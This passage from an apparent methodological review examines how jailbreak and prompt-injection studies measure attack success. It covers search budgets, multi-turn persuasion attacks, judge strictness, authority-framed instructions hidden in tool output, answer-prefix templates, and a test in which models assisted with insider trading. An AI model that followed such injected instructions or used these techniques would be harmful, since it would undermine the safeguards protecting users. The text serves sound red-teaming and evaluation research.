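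The number of tries each attack gets can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, the science-fiction story had an ASR of 32% with one try, while a rewriting attack reached 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers gave the same story five tries and limited the same rewriting method to one search of up to five rounds, the story's ASR rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

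The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as tries, so the experiment doesn't show which loss mattered more. Equal numbers of responses also don't mean equal effort, because the rewriting attack needs a model to rewrite its prompts. *Fair ASR* (2026) similarly notes that standard benchmarks use the same requests and judges for every attack but often leave each attack with its original search settings.

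### Gradual persuasion or more search

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful aim over several messages. Their inventors often say they work by gradual persuasion, in which the model accepts harmless steps and then finds it harder to refuse the last one. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports an ASR of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and credits the difference to gradual steering and refinement. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time, so retries alone could explain the whole gain, although five fresh tries would probably fall short of 88% because some requests are harder than others. A control would run the single-turn attack in five separate conversations per request and count how many requests succeed at least once.

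In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack with its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the model, then limited every attack to ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared the verdicts of each attack's own judge with those from a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

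| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

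Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer restart with new approaches. Foot-In-The-Door is named after the sales technique of winning a small concession before asking for a large one, so it is the clearest case of supposed gradual persuasion. Its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, almost entirely because of the change of judge.

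The three-judge rule may be too strict. If each judge independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would agree on only 73% of them. An attack may also stop when its own judge registers a success, so an attack with a lenient judge may end with a weak answer that it could have improved. Small gaps in ASR mean little here, since Crescendo's ASR rose by 5 points when its budget shrank, probably by chance.

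Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with those of other attacks. Replacing the component that writes the messages lowered the ASR most. Replacing the methods for revising failed messages and deciding when to retry had smaller effects. In Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict test, the message-writing component writes each message after seeing the model's replies, whereas in the other three attacks it plans the messages in advance. Adapting to the replies may therefore help, which is part of the persuasion account.

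However, these components also differ in wording, length and how openly they state the aim, so the comparison doesn't show that the gradual approach is responsible. Testing that would require keeping the last message the same and changing what comes before it, for instance by sending the last message alone, after the earlier messages in a different order, or after a neutral conversation of equal length.

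*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of splitting a prompt across messages and found the small average difference in success rates described earlier (21.0% against 24.1%). Among attacks that the model had understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%. The messages didn't adapt to the model's replies, so these results don't rule out that skilful steering has an effect.

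*MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn attacks also did better at ASR@1, where extra conversations can't explain the advantage. But its single-turn prompts came from a separate attack method, so the comparison combines the effect of the number of turns with the effect of how each method writes its prompts.

### Too few trials

A study can also be too small to detect an effect of meaning. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, hid an instruction in the output of the first tool an agent was expected to use. The study tested each framing of the instruction once on each of the same 20 tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. The agent followed the instruction in 12 trials (60%) with the authority framing and in 5 (25%) with the neutral framing.

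Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.054 for this difference. If framing had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. The p-value narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but this isn't evidence that framing has no effect. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 58 points, so the effect could be very small or very large. The interval excludes zero even though p is above 0.05 because the two methods use different approximations. A paired analysis would have been more suitable because both conditions used the same tasks.

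Rashidi calculates that a study needs about 28 trials per framing for an 80% chance of detecting a 35-point gap. With Fisher's test, it needs about 35 trials per framing. The true gap may be smaller than the observed one. If the rates were really 45% and 25%, a study would need at least 86 trials per framing.

Rashidi's abstract also describes the gap between the neutral wording (25%) and a persona (75%) as not significant, but Rashidi compared each framing only with the claim of authority and never tested this pair. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.004 for it, or about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible pairs, so the wording of the attack probably did matter. The persona itself may not have been the cause, because that version also told the agent that it had to act before answering the user, while the neutral version presented the action as an extra step.

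A success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. When Rashidi ran the claim of authority on Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent followed it in none of the 20 trials, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. In nine of the trials the agent used no tools, so it never saw the instruction. Counting only the other 11 raises the upper limit to 26%.

### One template or one published prompt

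A result may depend on parts of the prompt that the tester treats as routine. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent AdvBench requests to seven open models with up to eight billion parameters. They switched on and off a system prompt, a template that told the model how to begin its answer, and the attack itself. The table gives results for three of the models with the system prompt on and Base64 encoding as the attack.

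| Model | Plain request, with template | Base64, with template | Base64, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, trained on example answers | 80% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example answers | 23% | 85% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B, further trained on preferences | 20% | 12% | Below 1% |

On the first Zephyr model, the template alone achieved an ASR of 80%. Base64 added only 16 points, and it never worked without the template. A tester who reported only the middle column would wrongly conclude that Base64 defeats this model almost every time. On the other Zephyr model, the encoding lowered the ASR. The template asks the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, which is itself a known way to get past refusals.

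Some of these successes may not be real, since models this small can struggle to decode Base64 and may begin their reply as instructed without answering the request. The published tables also seem to mix percentages and fractions, but the entry given above as "below 1%" is under 1% either way.

Removing the system prompt had smaller effects. It raised the ASR of Base64 from 22% to 31% on Llama 2, lowered it from 96% to 93% on the first Zephyr model, and made no significant difference on two other models. Effects of this size can still distort a comparison if only one condition has a system prompt, as in part of Chowdhury and colleagues' study. Machado and colleagues also surveyed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only about 10% used statistical methods to analyse the ASR, or about 5% by a stricter count.

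Relying on one published prompt is also risky because the prompt may have entered the training data of later models. Success rates can vary widely between versions of the same prompt. Testers wrote 200 versions of an insider-trading scenario published in 2024, intended to have the same meaning but differing in length, and ran each 100 times on several models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. A Llama 3 model assisted with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the original prompt and about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3's rate rose from 0% with much shorter versions to about 30% with slightly shorter ones.

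The testers suspect that these models had learned something specific to the published prompt. But rates were also higher for new versions of about the same length, so exact wording can't be the whole explanation. The much shorter versions may also have lost some of the pressure that makes the scenario tempting. A tester would have judged the Llama model very unsafe using only the original prompt, but safe using only a short version.

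### What to report

An attack study should report the following:

- The whole family of prompts, including paraphrases that failed and versions the tester dropped. If a study shows only its best prompt, readers may mistake a lucky wording for a typical one, or a quirk of a published prompt for a general weakness. When the text is too dangerous to publish, the study can still give the number of versions and the result for each.
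- Token counts for the attack, the baseline and every control, using the target model's tokenizer. Without them, readers can't tell whether an effect credited to a story might come from its length.
- Matched controls and attempts, with the same system prompt, template, sampling settings and number of tries in every condition. Otherwise the attack gets credit for the extra search. The study should also give the baseline's success rate for a single try, and count any calls to models that help write or select the prompts.
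- A judge validated against human labels, with separate error rates for each model and each condition. This catches cases in which the attack changes how often the judge is wrong, as when a translated request comes back as a translation.
- Intervals for the differences between conditions, not just for each rate. They keep readers from treating a chance gap as an effect, or a result just above p = 0.05 as proof of no effect. The calculation should pair results for the same request and avoid counting near-duplicate requests as independent evidence.
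- Null results, with the number of trials and the largest effect they leave open. If studies publish only their successes, an attack will look more reliable than it is. A null result from a small test can also make a model look safer than it is. By Kaur's calculation, it takes 299 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer when the true rate is 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.
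- A claim no wider than the contrast tested. Unless a control or a factorial design separates the story from the attack's other changes, the result applies only to the whole attack, on the models tested.
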